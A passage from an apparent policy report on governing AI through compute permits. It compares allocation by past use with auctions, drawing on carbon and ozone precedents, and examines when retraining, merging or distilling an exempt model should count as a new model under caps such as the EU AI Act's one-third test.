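The benchmark gives fewer permits to Alder, which uses the most computation per request, and more to Cedar, which uses the least. Elm has no past use and no output, so it gets permits only at the auction. A government could instead set aside a reserve for newcomers. If it held back 10 permits for Elm and divided the rest by past use, the others would receive 54, 27 and 9.

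### The EU Emissions Trading System

The EU began trading emission permits in 2005. In the trial phase, which ran until the end of 2007, each government chose its own total and had to give away at least 95% of its permits. Most governments relied heavily on past emissions to allocate them, although they had few verified figures and often depended on what companies told them.

The first verified data, published in spring 2006, showed that companies had emitted about 4% less in 2005 than their permits allowed. Some had probably cut emissions, so not all of the gap was over-allocation. Even so, the price of a permit fell from about €30 to less than half that within weeks. Companies could not carry trial permits into the next phase, and by late 2007 a permit cost a few cents.

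Power companies profited by charging customers for permits they had received free. A coal plant emits roughly 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. With permits at €20 a tonne, each megawatt-hour uses up permits the company could have sold for €18, so it adds some or all of the €18 to its price. Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated in 2006 that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on between 60% and 100% of the value of their permits.

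The EU responded by selling more permits. Power plants have usually had to buy theirs since 2013, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, while manufacturers still receive some free permits because they might otherwise move production abroad. The EU now allocates permits mainly by auction, according to *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* by ICAP, an association of governments that run carbon markets.

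The EU now uses benchmarks to allocate free permits. It ranks the plants that make a product by emissions per unit of output and sets the benchmark at the average of the cleanest 10% (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Plants in sectors at risk of moving abroad receive permits for 100% of the benchmark level, so a plant that emits more than the benchmark has to cut its emissions or buy more permits.

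Free permits have been hard to abolish. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020) found that they still made up more than 40% of all permits and that the EU had done little to target them at the industries that needed them. *The Phantom Leakage* (2021), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, called for ending them for energy-intensive industry to avoid windfall profits.

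Emissions from the power stations and factories in the system still fell by about half between 2005 and 2024, according to the European Commission, though cheaper wind and solar power helped. Giving permits away mainly affected who got the money. The cap did little in its first years because governments had issued too many permits, which they could also have done with an auction.

### Baseline years in the Montreal Protocol

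The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave quotas to countries. Industrialised countries had to hold their use of the main CFCs, gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Later amendments required a complete phase-out by 1996. The baseline year had ended before the countries signed, so no country could raise its quota by producing more.

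The Montreal Protocol's negotiators wrote an exception because the Soviet Union had factories under construction. A country could add the output of a CFC plant to its 1986 baseline if it had begun or ordered the plant before 16 September 1987 and had provided for it in national legislation before 1987. It also had to finish the plant by the end of 1990, and its total use could not exceed 0.5 kilograms per person. A compute regime could treat half-built data centres the same way.

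Developing countries received a later baseline, their average use from 1995 to 1997, and did not have to freeze their use until 1999. Extra use during the baseline years could therefore raise their quotas. But the protocol also capped the baseline at 0.3 kilograms per person, so a country of 100 million people could not claim more than 30,000 tonnes, however much it used.

The United States divided its own CFC quota among companies by their 1986 production and imports. Officials expected the resulting scarcity to earn the country's producers, of which there were only five, billions of dollars. Congress taxed the chemicals from 1990, initially at $1.37 per pound, partly to recover this windfall. A government can therefore give permits away and still take back much of their value through a tax.

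### Inflating the baseline

Developers who expect the government to allocate permits by past compute use have a reason to use more before that use is measured. This resembles the rush to finish a model before a cut-off date, except that every extra unit of compute counts toward the allocation, even if the developer doesn't finish a model.

If Alder doubles its use in the baseline year to 240 units, total use rises to 320. Alder then gets 75 permits instead of 60, while Birch gets 18.75, Cedar 6.25 and Elm still none. If the baseline sets permits for only one year, Alder gains 15 permits from 120 extra units, which is profitable only if a permit is worth more than eight times the cost of a unit of computation. If the government uses the same baseline for ten years, Alder gains 150 permits, and the extra use is profitable once a permit is worth more than 0.8 times that cost. The extra computation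 may also produce a useful model.

If Birch and Cedar also double their use, the allocation returns to 60, 30 and 10. Nobody has gained any permits, and the developers have done twice as much training just before a rule meant to limit it takes effect.

Small developers gain more from each extra unit because their own use hardly affects the total. If only Elm acts and uses 20 units in the baseline year, it gets 9.1 permits, whereas Alder's allocation would rise by only 3.6 if it alone added 20 units. A newcomer that hears about the plan in time therefore has an especially strong incentive to buy chips.

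With the simpler formula, *γ* × *H*, an inflated baseline pushes the total above the cap. At a fixed *γ* of 0.5, doubling Alder's baseline gives it 120 permits without reducing anyone else's, and the total rises to 160. Something similar could happen if each country set its own total from its own declared use, as EU governments did in the trial phase.

Averaging use over several years weakens the incentive. If the baseline were a three-year average and Alder doubled its use only in the last year, its average would be 160 and it would get 66.7 permits. Using only years that have already ended removes the incentive. Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, American regulators divided quotas for HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs, based on each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019.

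However, old baselines fit AI poorly because the industry grows fast. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, a baseline from two years ago would reflect an industry about a seventh of today's size and might leave out a developer that now serves millions of people. A recent baseline is more accurate but easier to inflate. Regulators could compromise by using the last full year before the first public proposal.

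Regimes that keep updating the baseline create a permanent incentive to overuse. European airports largely give take-off and landing slots to the airlines that held them the year before, provided the airline used at least 80% of them. When the pandemic cut demand in 2020, some airlines flew nearly empty planes to keep their slots until the EU suspended the rule. In December 2021, after the EU had brought back a weaker version, Lufthansa's chief executive said the group would have to operate 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter. He was lobbying for a looser rule, so he may have overstated the number, but a developer that had to use its compute permits or lose them would have the same incentive to run unnecessary training.

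Permits that lapse when a site closes also give companies a reason to keep old plants running. In the first two phases of the EU system, Britain took free permits away from closed sites and initially gave them to newcomers. According to the National Audit Office (2012), which audits British public spending, this removed the advantage that free permits gave existing plants over new ones, but it did not give industry the strongest possible incentive to cut emissions.

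### When the first allocation does not matter

Under certain conditions, the initial allocation of permits does not affect who ends up using them. Hahn and Stavins (2011), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property. If it holds, trading also meets the cap at the lowest total cost, so a government can allocate permits in whatever way wins political support.

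In the example of the four developers, Alder receives 60 permits under past-use allocation but would buy only 45 at $10 million each. The other 15 are worth less than that to Alder, so it sells five to Cedar and ten to Elm. The developers' final use is 45, 30, 15 and 10, the same as after the auction. If Alder had inflated its baseline and received 75 permits, it would sell 30, and final use would still be the same.

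The allocation method still determines who receives the permits' $1 billion value. The government collects it in an auction, whereas past-use allocation gives it to the developers, including $600 million to Alder. Inflating the baseline shifts another $150 million from Birch and Cedar to Alder.

Bornstein and Bedi's model of an AI company has the same property, although they don't discuss it. Each company weighs better performance from more computation against the cost *a* of each unit and the permit price *b*. Its best choice is to use (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)) units, where *k* describes how quickly extra computation improves performance. This amount doesn't depend on how many permits the company received. With *k* = 1 and both *a* and *b* at 0.01, every company uses about 7.1 units, compared with 10 if permits weren't required. A company that received 10 permits sells 2.9, and one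 that received 5 buys 2.1.

Evidence from pollution markets partly supports the theory. Meredith Fowlie and Jeffrey Perloff studied RECLAIM, a Los Angeles-area market for permits to emit nitrogen oxides, and found in 2013 that they could not reject the independence property once they accounted for how regulators had chosen the allocations. But RECLAIM had hundreds of participants, and none could have kept a competitor out of its industry by refusing to sell permits.

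### Why trade in compute permits may fail

The theory of permit trading assumes many buyers and sellers who take the price as given, but five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Hahn showed in 1984 that when one company can move the price, the final result depends on how many permits that company receives. If it starts with more than it needs, it holds back some of the extra permits to keep the price high.

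Competition between developers makes this worse. Suppose Elm would pay $12 million for a permit that is worth $9 million to Alder. Alder would normally sell. But if Elm used the permit to build a competing service that cost Alder $15 million in lost profits, selling would leave Alder $3 million worse off even if it had no use for the permit, so Alder would keep it. Elm would then get no permit from either the first allocation or the market.

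Hoarding permits without ever using them hurts competition but does not weaken the cap, because it means less training. Saving permits for later can weaken the cap. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies bank unused permits, as carbon markets do. If Alder banked all 60 of its training permits each year for four years, it could use 240 on a single run, more than twice the annual cap for all developers. Training permits should therefore expire, or the regime should also limit the size of each run.

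Trading compute quotas can increase danger even when the total stays constant. A hundred training runs of 10^25 FLOP are probably less dangerous than one run of 10^27, because the larger run is much more likely to produce a model more capable than any that exist. In a market, the developer who could profit most from permits would get the most, and that may be the developer planning the largest run. Carbon trading doesn't have this problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever a company emits it.

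Governments may also forbid permit trading on security grounds. The United States and China, for example, might allow trade only among their own companies and allies. Suppose Alder and Birch are in one country, Cedar and Elm are in another, and permits can't cross the border. Under past-use allocation, Alder's country has 90 permits and Elm's has 10, whereas free trade would make the split 75 to 25. Without cross-border trade, the first allocation between countries is nearly final, so negotiators would argue about it much harder.

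Regulators must also decide whose past use counts. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing capacity from cloud companies. If permits go to the owners of chips, Amazon or Microsoft would receive permits for training that their customers did. If permits go to developers, cloud companies could be left with chips that nobody has a permit to use. If the final allocation after trading is independent of the initial one, this choice would not affect who trains models. But if cloud companies received the permits, developers would first have to buy them from a supplier that is also a competitor.

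### The American country caps

The closest thing to a real compute quota was an American export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last week of the Biden administration. Under the rule, the United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and about twenty other countries stayed under the existing near-ban. The rule capped every other country at 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

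The cap ignored past use and population. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000. The United States could double the cap for a government that gave it security assurances.

The cap counted only chips exported from the rule's effective date, 13 January 2025, even though the rule calls it a "cumulative maximum installed base". (The bureau's web page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), gave 1 January instead.) A country that already had 30,000 H100s could therefore reach 80,000, while a country with none could reach 50,000. Chips that broke, disappeared or left the country would stop counting, so a country could replace them.

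Data centre companies outside the allied group could apply for their own caps if they met security requirements. Each company could install up to about 40,000 H100-equivalents per country in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. The bureau chose these limits to keep the clusters about twelve months behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. Chips installed under these caps did not count towards the country's total.

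Companies from the United States and allied countries faced limits based on how much AI computing power they owned. A company with the broadest authorisation could put at most 25% of its total outside the allied group, and at most 7% in any single country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half at home. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that American export regulations had never contained such a location requirement.

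These percentages worked much like allocation by past use. A company with a million H100s could install 70,000 in Malaysia, while one with 100,000 could install only 7,000. The smaller company could grow its quota by buying more chips at home. This suited the US government, which wanted data centres built in America.

The caps never operated. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and shortly before that date the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The text seems to have stayed in the regulations for some time. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) amended one of the paragraphs that the framework had used, when it relaxed licensing for exports of chips such as the H200 to China. Because the caps never operated, there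 is no evidence of how countries or companies would have traded, hoarded or evaded their quotas.

### Proposals for tradable compute permits

Regulators who cap compute can allocate quotas on a basis other than past use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists allocation as one of three ways to govern AI through chips, along with visibility and enforcement. Its aims for allocation include speeding up beneficial uses, spreading AI development more widely and changing the overall pace of AI progress. Allocating quotas by past use does not directly serve any of these aims.

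Bornstein and Bedi want permits to be free because they expect developers to move abroad if they have to pay. Their cap covers only the computation that companies use to run models for customers, so it would do nothing to stop a dangerous training run. They think a cap on all AI computation would be harsh and unrealistic, and they aim to reduce energy use and give small companies a better chance.

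A licensing regime should set separate quotas for training and inference. By one estimate, an average query takes about 8×10^14 FLOP and OpenAI handles about 2.5 billion queries a day. That comes to 2×10^24 FLOP a day, twice MIRI's cap for a whole training run. If one quota covered both, a developer's past use would largely reflect how many customers it had, and it could turn away customers to free up quota for training.

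One proposal would allocate permits using a benchmark, measured as the power needed per unit of computation, rather than give every company the same number. But it counts computation itself as the company's output. A company that exactly meets the benchmark and has an adjustment factor of 1 therefore receives enough permits to repeat all the computation in its baseline period, and using more this year raises its later allocation. This keeps the incentive to save electricity but removes most of the incentive to compute less. The proposal's proof that companies use fewer FLOP misses this effect because it covers only a single year with a fixed allocation and a fixed permit price.

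A scheme called "Plan A" (Larsen and colleagues, 2026) uses auctions instead. As *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes it, countries would cap their total production of robots and computing hardware and restrict AI-run industry to special zones. The state would sell companies permits to build, which they could trade freely, and pay the proceeds to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

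*Redistributive Policies* compares this with a tax on capital that funds a basic income. Ownership would stay concentrated, but the public would share the revenue. The charge would be harder to evade than a later tax because companies must pay it before they build, at least if inspectors watched the zones closely.

Permits to build seem to leave out chips that already exist. If so, a company that owned 100,000 H100s when the rules took effect would keep them free of charge, and each would gain value as permits made new chips more expensive. An auction of permits to build can therefore include a large exemption based on past ownership. A yearly permit to operate chips would cover existing ones too, but it would also make owners pay to run chips they had bought lawfully.

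### Whether past use creates a claim

One moral argument for basing quotas on past use is that a sudden cut would harm those who have come to rely on that use. A company that used computation lawfully may have hired staff, signed contracts and attracted customers who depend on it. The philosopher Carl Knight made a similar argument about carbon in "Moderate Emissions Grandfathering" (2014). He held that high past emissions can justify somewhat larger permits because cutting from a high level burdens people more, but that this is only one consideration among several.

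Bornstein and Bedi make a version of this argument for AI. They say it would be unfair to give OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, as many permits as Harvey AI, a much smaller company, because OpenAI would have to limit its service. This argument supports generous permits for inference, but it gives little support to permits for training the next model, because no customers rely on that model yet.

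Another argument starts from John Locke's theory of property, which holds that people can come to own an unowned thing by working on it, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. In 2011, Luc Bovens applied the theory to carbon emissions and argued that long use of the atmosphere can create some claim to keep using it. For the argument to apply to AI, developers must have left enough for others. Perhaps they did before a cap, since anyone with the money could order chips. Once a cap makes computation scarce, every permit given to one developer is one that another cannot have, so Locke's condition fails.

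Critics can also point out that past use mostly reflects money and an early start. Epoch AI found in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% in China. Allocation by past use would give these countries roughly those shares. Equal shares per person would give the United States about 4%, China 17% and India 18%. But India could not use most of its permits soon and would have to sell them, if it could find buyers and security rules allowed the sales.

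Past use is hardest to defend as a basis for quotas when that use caused the problem. People who burned coal in 1900 did not know about climate change, but the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies then trained larger models. The companies can answer that the training was legal, that much of it was useful and that stopping alone would have left the field to less careful competitors. These arguments may excuse them from punishment, but do not justify giving the companies valuable quotas for free.

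Reliance is the strongest argument for allocating by past use, but it weakens with time because staff, customers and investors can adjust, which favours a temporary allocation. A government could allocate all inference permits by past use in the first year, auction another fifth of them each year after that, and auction training permits from the start. In the third year, Alder would still receive 36 of its original 60 inference permits free, and Elm could bid for any of the 40 on sale.

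## Modifications that end a model's exemption

A government can cut a compute quota a little every year, but an exemption for a particular model does not shrink over time. A licensing regime therefore needs a rule for when changes to an exempt model make it a new one. Without such a rule, the owner could retrain the model every few months under the same name until it was far more capable than the one the regulator exempted. If the rule is too strict, the owner has a reason to leave faults in place, because repairing them would end the exemption.

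### Older high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has such a rule for high-risk AI systems, like hiring software. Their providers must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the systems meet the legal requirements. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after the system goes on sale that the provider did not plan for in that assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. A system modified in this way counts as new and needs another assessment.

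Recital 128 of the EU AI Act gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. Changes that a system undergoes as it keeps learning during use do not count as substantial modifications if the provider defined them in advance and covered them in the first assessment.

Article 111(2) of the EU AI Act exempts systems already on the market from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly after the rules take effect. Under Recital 177, "significant change" means the same in substance as "substantial modification". Since the Digital Omnibus, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. A hiring tool that is on sale before December 2027 and never changes significantly could stay exempt indefinitely. However, systems intended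 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing changes.

Under the official text of the European Union's Omnibus, the exemption covers a "type and model" of system, so a provider that has lawfully sold one copy before the date can keep selling identical copies afterwards without certification. A company could sell a single copy of its hiring tool in November 2027 and thousands more over the next decade. This makes the deadline very easy to beat, but the company would have to keep the design unchanged, which is hard for a product that competes with newer software.

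Providers still have little guidance on which updates are significant. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that in June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification.

### The one-third test for general-purpose models

The AI Act has no equivalent definition for general-purpose models like Heron, so the European Commission supplied a test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). Under this test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes this has happened when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

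Developers rarely publish their training computation, so the guidelines include fallback limits for companies that don't know the figure and can't estimate it. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3×10^22) for other general-purpose models.

The Commission chose a ratio because training on a given amount of text takes more computation for a larger model. A model with a trillion weights takes about a hundred times as much computation to train as one with ten billion weights on the same text. A fixed limit would therefore allow much larger changes to small models than to big ones.

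A company that passes the one-third limit has to document its modification, but not the original model. If the original poses systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified version does too, so the company must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and according to the guidelines, few modifications reach the limit today.

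The test does not apply to the original developer. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run begins, whether before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If Heron's owner tripled the model's training computation while building on the same pre-training run, the Commission would still consider it the same model. If OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra on the base model of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the Commission would probably regard them as one model.

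The EU gives providers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers a model's whole lifecycle, so providers can keep improving these models without having to comply sooner. The harm is limited because the extension is short and the full duties then apply to the improved model. Under a training cap, an exemption that covered a model's whole lifecycle would let its owner train it without limit.

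The rules are less clear when an outside company modifies an old model. Less than three weeks before the guidelines appeared, Simmons & Simmons argued that every modified version should inherit the extra time. Otherwise, the firm argued, a retailer that adjusted a few weights in an old model could face duties that the original developer did not yet have, without any documentation of the original. The guidelines largely solve this problem because they do not treat small modifiers as providers. They do not address whether models with larger changes inherit the extra time, but such a model would reach the market after the cut-off date, so its new provider would probably have to comply at once. Under the law firm's proposal, a company could have used ten times the original computation to modify an old model and still claimed the extra time.

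### Three limits on one model

The one-third test is much more permissive than other proposed limits. Suppose Heron's owner added 10^25 FLOP of post-training before the cut-off date, bringing the exempt version's total to 6×10^25 FLOP. The table compares three limits on further training and shows how long 10,000 H100s would take to reach each one, running at half their peak 16-bit speed.

| Limit | Largest change to Heron (FLOP) | Share of Heron's training | Time on 10,000 H100s |
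|---|---|---|---|
| One third, from the Commission | 2×10^25 | 33% | 47 days |
| 15%, from Pistillo and Villalobos | 9×10^24 | 15% | 21 days |
| 10^23 per run, from the MIRI draft | 10^23 | 0.17% | 5.6 hours |

The MIRI draft's limit is 200 times lower than the Commission's because MIRI wanted to prevent existing models from becoming much more capable, whereas the Commission wanted to determine which company should write the documentation and assess the risks. If drafters copied the one-third test into a regime with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, Heron's owner could use twenty times as much computation on one update as a competitor could use to train a new model.

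The 15% figure comes from Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They wanted to determine when fine-tuning should count towards an American reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which has since been repealed. They worried that a developer could train a model to just below the threshold and then complete its training through fine-tuning.

To find that point, they asked how much extra training produces a detectable improvement. They used data from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, which measured how a model's prediction error, called its loss, falls with more training. Random variation in the loss is about 1%, so a fall of about 2% is needed for 95% confidence that the extra training helped. In this data, loss is roughly proportional to computation raised to the power −0.15. If *r* is the ratio of new to old computation, then

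*r*^(−0.15) = 0.98, so *r* = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

The developer therefore needs 14.4% more computation, which Pistillo and Villalobos round up to 15%.

This calculation assumes that the extra training resembles the original training, but post-training usually targets particular abilities and can improve them much more with less computation. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves show three model families whose test scores rose markedly after fine-tuning with less than 10% of the original computation. They also cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks using between 0.1% and 1% of it.

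DeepSeek-R1 is a harder test of the three limits. Scher and colleagues put the training of its base model, V3, at 3×10^24 FLOP. By the earlier estimate, the final reinforcement-learning stage took about 1.5×10^23 FLOP, or 5% of that, and the whole project, including the preliminary model, took about 5×10^23, or 17%. The upgrade would have stayed under the one-third limit on either count. It would have exceeded the 15% limit only if the regulator had included the preliminary model, while the final stage alone would have exceeded the MIRI limit by a small margin.

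A fixed threshold like MIRI's also becomes a smaller share of a model's training computation as models grow. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. That FLOP threshold is 30% of the original computation for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and 3% for one trained with 10^27. The bill generally covered only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so it would not have covered Heron.

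The ratios are also hard to apply precisely because the Commission accepts estimates of training computation that are within 30% of the true figure. With that margin, Heron's one-third limit could fall anywhere from 1.4×10^25 to 2.6×10^25 FLOP, and its owner would have an incentive to choose a high estimate. For recent models, an inspector who has the training logs can remove most of this uncertainty.

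None of the three limits applies when an owner improves the software around a model without changing its weights. Even for retraining, it is better to combine a limit on computation with tests of what the modified model can do. The Commission's underlying standard, a significant change in capabilities, already allows this combination, but most companies will probably check only the amount of computation.

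### Whether small changes add up

A limit on each modification achieves little if owners can split one large change into many small ones. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the international law firm Orrick, notes that the Commission's guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications count together towards the one-third limit. Orrick advises companies to track them anyway, because the Commission emphasises a model's whole lifecycle. Pistillo and Villalobos explicitly apply their 15% threshold to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate".

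Suppose Heron's owner retrains the model once a month with 3×10^24 FLOP, about a week's work for 10,000 H100s. Each update is 5% of the original training. This is how the total grows:

| Months | Total added (FLOP) | Share of original | Above 15% in total? | Above one third in total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×10^24 | 5% | No | No |
| 3 | 9×10^24 | 15% | No, exactly at the limit | No |
| 4 | 1.2×10^25 | 20% | Yes | No |
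| 6 | 1.8×10^25 | 30% | Yes | No |
| 7 | 2.1×10^25 | 35% | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | 3.6×10^25 | 60% | Yes | Yes |

If the regulator adds up the updates, the exemption ends in the fourth month under the 15% limit and in the seventh under the one-third limit. If it judges each update separately, Heron stays exempt forever under both. The MIRI draft would block even the first update, which is thirty times the draft's limit for a single run, though an owner could avoid that limit with many smaller runs.

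The regulator also has to decide which version to compare each change with. If the limit is a third of the latest version's computation, it grows with every update. Four changes, each just within the limit, could raise Heron's total from 6×10^25 FLOP to 8×10^25, then to about 10.7×10^25, 14.2×10^25 and 19×10^25, more than three times the original. Comparing every change with the version registered at the cut-off date prevents this.

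A permanent limit on the total would hardly affect an owner who only wants to keep a model in good repair. At 10^22 FLOP a year, an ample allowance for repairs, the owner would need 900 years to reach 15%. A regulator could still reset the total after testing the updated model and approving it as a new reference version.

Owners can also split a model into branches. One team might train a medical version of Heron with 8×10^24 FLOP and another a legal version with the same amount, so that each stays below 15%. Engineers can then average the two sets of weights to produce a merged model with 1.6×10^25 FLOP of new training, or 27% of the original computation. The Commission's guidelines count the computation used to produce all the weights that went into a merged model, and a regime that adds up changes should do the same.

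### Counting a model's ancestors

Merging is a simple case of the wider question of how much of the computation used to train earlier models should count towards a new one. Ancestor compute is the computation used to train the models that a developer builds a new model from or teaches it with. If a regime ignores ancestor compute, Heron's owner could use Heron to train a successor and declare only the successor's own training run.

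Anthony Aguirre sets out a method for counting ancestor compute in the appendixes to his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He starts from a "compute causal graph", which includes every computation whose result, if different, could have changed the model's output. For a model trained only on human-written text, the total is just the compute used in its training run. For a fine-tuned model, it is the base model's compute plus the compute used for fine-tuning and preparing the data. For a distilled model, which learns from another model's outputs, it includes the training compute of both the student and the teacher.

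The Commission takes a narrower approach, as this comparison shows.

| Does this computation count? | Commission | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model of a fine-tuned version | Yes | Yes |
| Training the teacher of a distilled model | No | Yes |
| Writing private training data with AI | Yes, including samples that the developer throws away | Yes |
| Writing AI text that is publicly available | No | Yes, unless people have changed it significantly |
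| Trial models that people reject | No, if the company gains only lessons from them | No |

Suppose a company uses 5×10^23 FLOP to train a small model, Wren, on answers generated by Heron, and generating those answers took another 2×10^23 FLOP. The Commission's method gives Wren a total of 7×10^23 FLOP, which is below MIRI's cap of 10^24. Aguirre's method also counts Heron's own training, so it gives a total of about 6.07×10^25 FLOP, roughly sixty times the cap.

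Pistillo and Villalobos offer two remedies that need less bookkeeping. A regulator could apply its rules to every student whose teacher was above the threshold, whatever the student's own size. It could also adjust for the computation that distillation saves, which they put at up to a factor of ten, so Wren's 5×10^23 FLOP could count as 5×10^24 and exceed the cap. The saving varies a lot. In one experiment they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computation, a factor of only 2.5.

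They also describe an "incognito" teacher, a large model that a developer never releases and uses only to train products below the threshold. An exemption for unreleased models would make this legal unless the regime also counted a model's ancestors. Even then, inspectors could not find the teacher by examining the student's weights, so they would need the developer's logs.

Under a low cap, counting the compute used to train a model's ancestors has much the same effect as a run-only permit. Heron already exceeds a cap of 10^24 FLOP, so any version trained further, or any student that learned from Heron, would exceed it too. The regulator would have to explicitly allow repairs. Under Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, however, Heron's owner could add another 9.4×10^26 FLOP, more than fifteen times what Heron has used so far.

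A stricter proposal, published online, would count every computation in a training run's history back to before September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The count would include the computation used to train the base models, any models that may have written some of the training data, and those models' own ancestors. A developer could avoid this count by starting from random weights and using only data that demonstrably existed before September 2021. The proposal also weights operations by number format, counting a 16-bit multiplication as 1.2 units and an 8-bit one as 1, whereas the Commission counts all operations equally.

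This rule would close nearly every route from an exempt model to a new one, but it would be very hard to apply. The internet now contains a great deal of unlabelled AI text. A developer that used recent web pages might have to count the training of every major chatbot, in which case almost any new model would exceed the cap. The Commission leaves out public AI-written text because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other text. With that exception, however, Heron's owner could publish Heron's answers on a website and then train a new model on them.

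Aguirre's method falls between these two, but it depends on what counts as a significant human change. A company could pay people to lightly reword Heron's answers, then claim that the chain of ancestors stopped there. A workable compromise would be to count a model as an ancestor whenever a developer knowingly uses its weights or outputs, and to ignore AI text that the developer collected from the open web without targeting any model. Investigators would then need evidence of what the developer knew, as they do in many fraud cases.

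### Old power plants and the "major modification"

For about fifty years, American air-pollution law has had rules on when changes to an old plant make it count as new. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national emission standards for new and modified plants and left most existing ones to the states. Under New Source Review, a permit scheme added by amendments in 1977, anyone who builds a large new plant or makes a "major modification" to an old one must first get a permit and generally install modern pollution controls.

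Under Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules, a major modification is a physical or operational change that significantly increases a plant's emissions. For sulphur dioxide, the threshold is 40 tons a year. The rules exclude routine maintenance, repair and replacement. This exclusion caused decades of disputes because a power company can rebuild most of a plant by replacing one part after another.

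One of the first big cases concerned the Port Washington power station in Wisconsin, whose five coal-fired units dated from between 1935 and 1950. Its owner wanted to replace major components so that the plant could run until 2010. In *Wisconsin Electric Power v. Reilly* (1990), a federal appeals court agreed with the EPA that the work was not routine, based on its nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost. The judges warned that accepting the company's reading would open "vistas of indefinite immunity". The decision gave the EPA a sensible test, but owners could not easily predict the result.

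In November 1999, the federal government sued seven power companies, claiming that they had rebuilt old plants for years while calling the work maintenance. American Electric Power settled its case in 2007 and agreed to spend about $4.6 billion on pollution controls. Duke Energy argued that its work had not raised the hourly emission rate of its boilers, though it allowed the boilers to run for more hours each year. In *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could look at annual emissions. An AI regulator would face a similar choice between limiting the size of each training run and limiting the combined size of all runs.

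In 2003, the EPA also tried a numerical rule, which treated equipment replacement as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the value of the whole unit and met certain other conditions. An appeals court struck the rule down in 2006 because the law covers "any physical change" that increases emissions. A percentage limit for AI models would therefore be safer from legal challenge if legislators wrote it into the law.

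The EPA treats successive projects as one if they are substantially related, and presumes that projects three or more years apart are separate. AI developers update their models weeks or months apart, so a similar rule would count most series of updates as one project if it treated all training on the same weights as related.

Exempt plants did stay in use longer, according to a 1993 study of 44 power companies by the economists Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue. They estimated that regulation had raised the average age of generating equipment by about 3.3 years, or roughly a quarter, but found no statistically significant effect of this ageing on total emissions. The Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, later found that units that had begun operating by 1978 produced 45% of the electricity from fossil-fuel units in 2010, but 75% of the sulphur dioxide. This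 comparison does not show how many exempt plants would have closed without the exemption.

The modification test also discouraged improvements. John List, Daniel Millimet and Warren McHone found in 2004 that New Source Review made plants in New York State less likely to modify their equipment and did little to speed up the closure of dirty plants. James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram reported in 2012 that power companies invested less in vulnerable old plants after the government began enforcing the rules more strictly, though they found no clear effect on emissions. The owner of an exempt AI model may likewise avoid useful retraining for fear of losing the exemption. A cap would give owners a stronger reason to keep old models than power companies had to keep old plants, because a power company could at least build a new plant if it met the standards.

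A regime should exempt safety training only up to a fixed amount of computation and test the result, whatever the owner's intentions, because safety training can also make a model more capable. Training that teaches Heron to follow instructions more reliably, for example, may also make it better at long tasks that its owner could not previously trust it to do. The EPA's 2002 exemption for pollution-control projects at plants had a similar problem, since those projects could reduce one pollutant while increasing another. An appeals court rejected that exemption in 2005 because the law did not provide for it.

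### Medical devices approved by likeness

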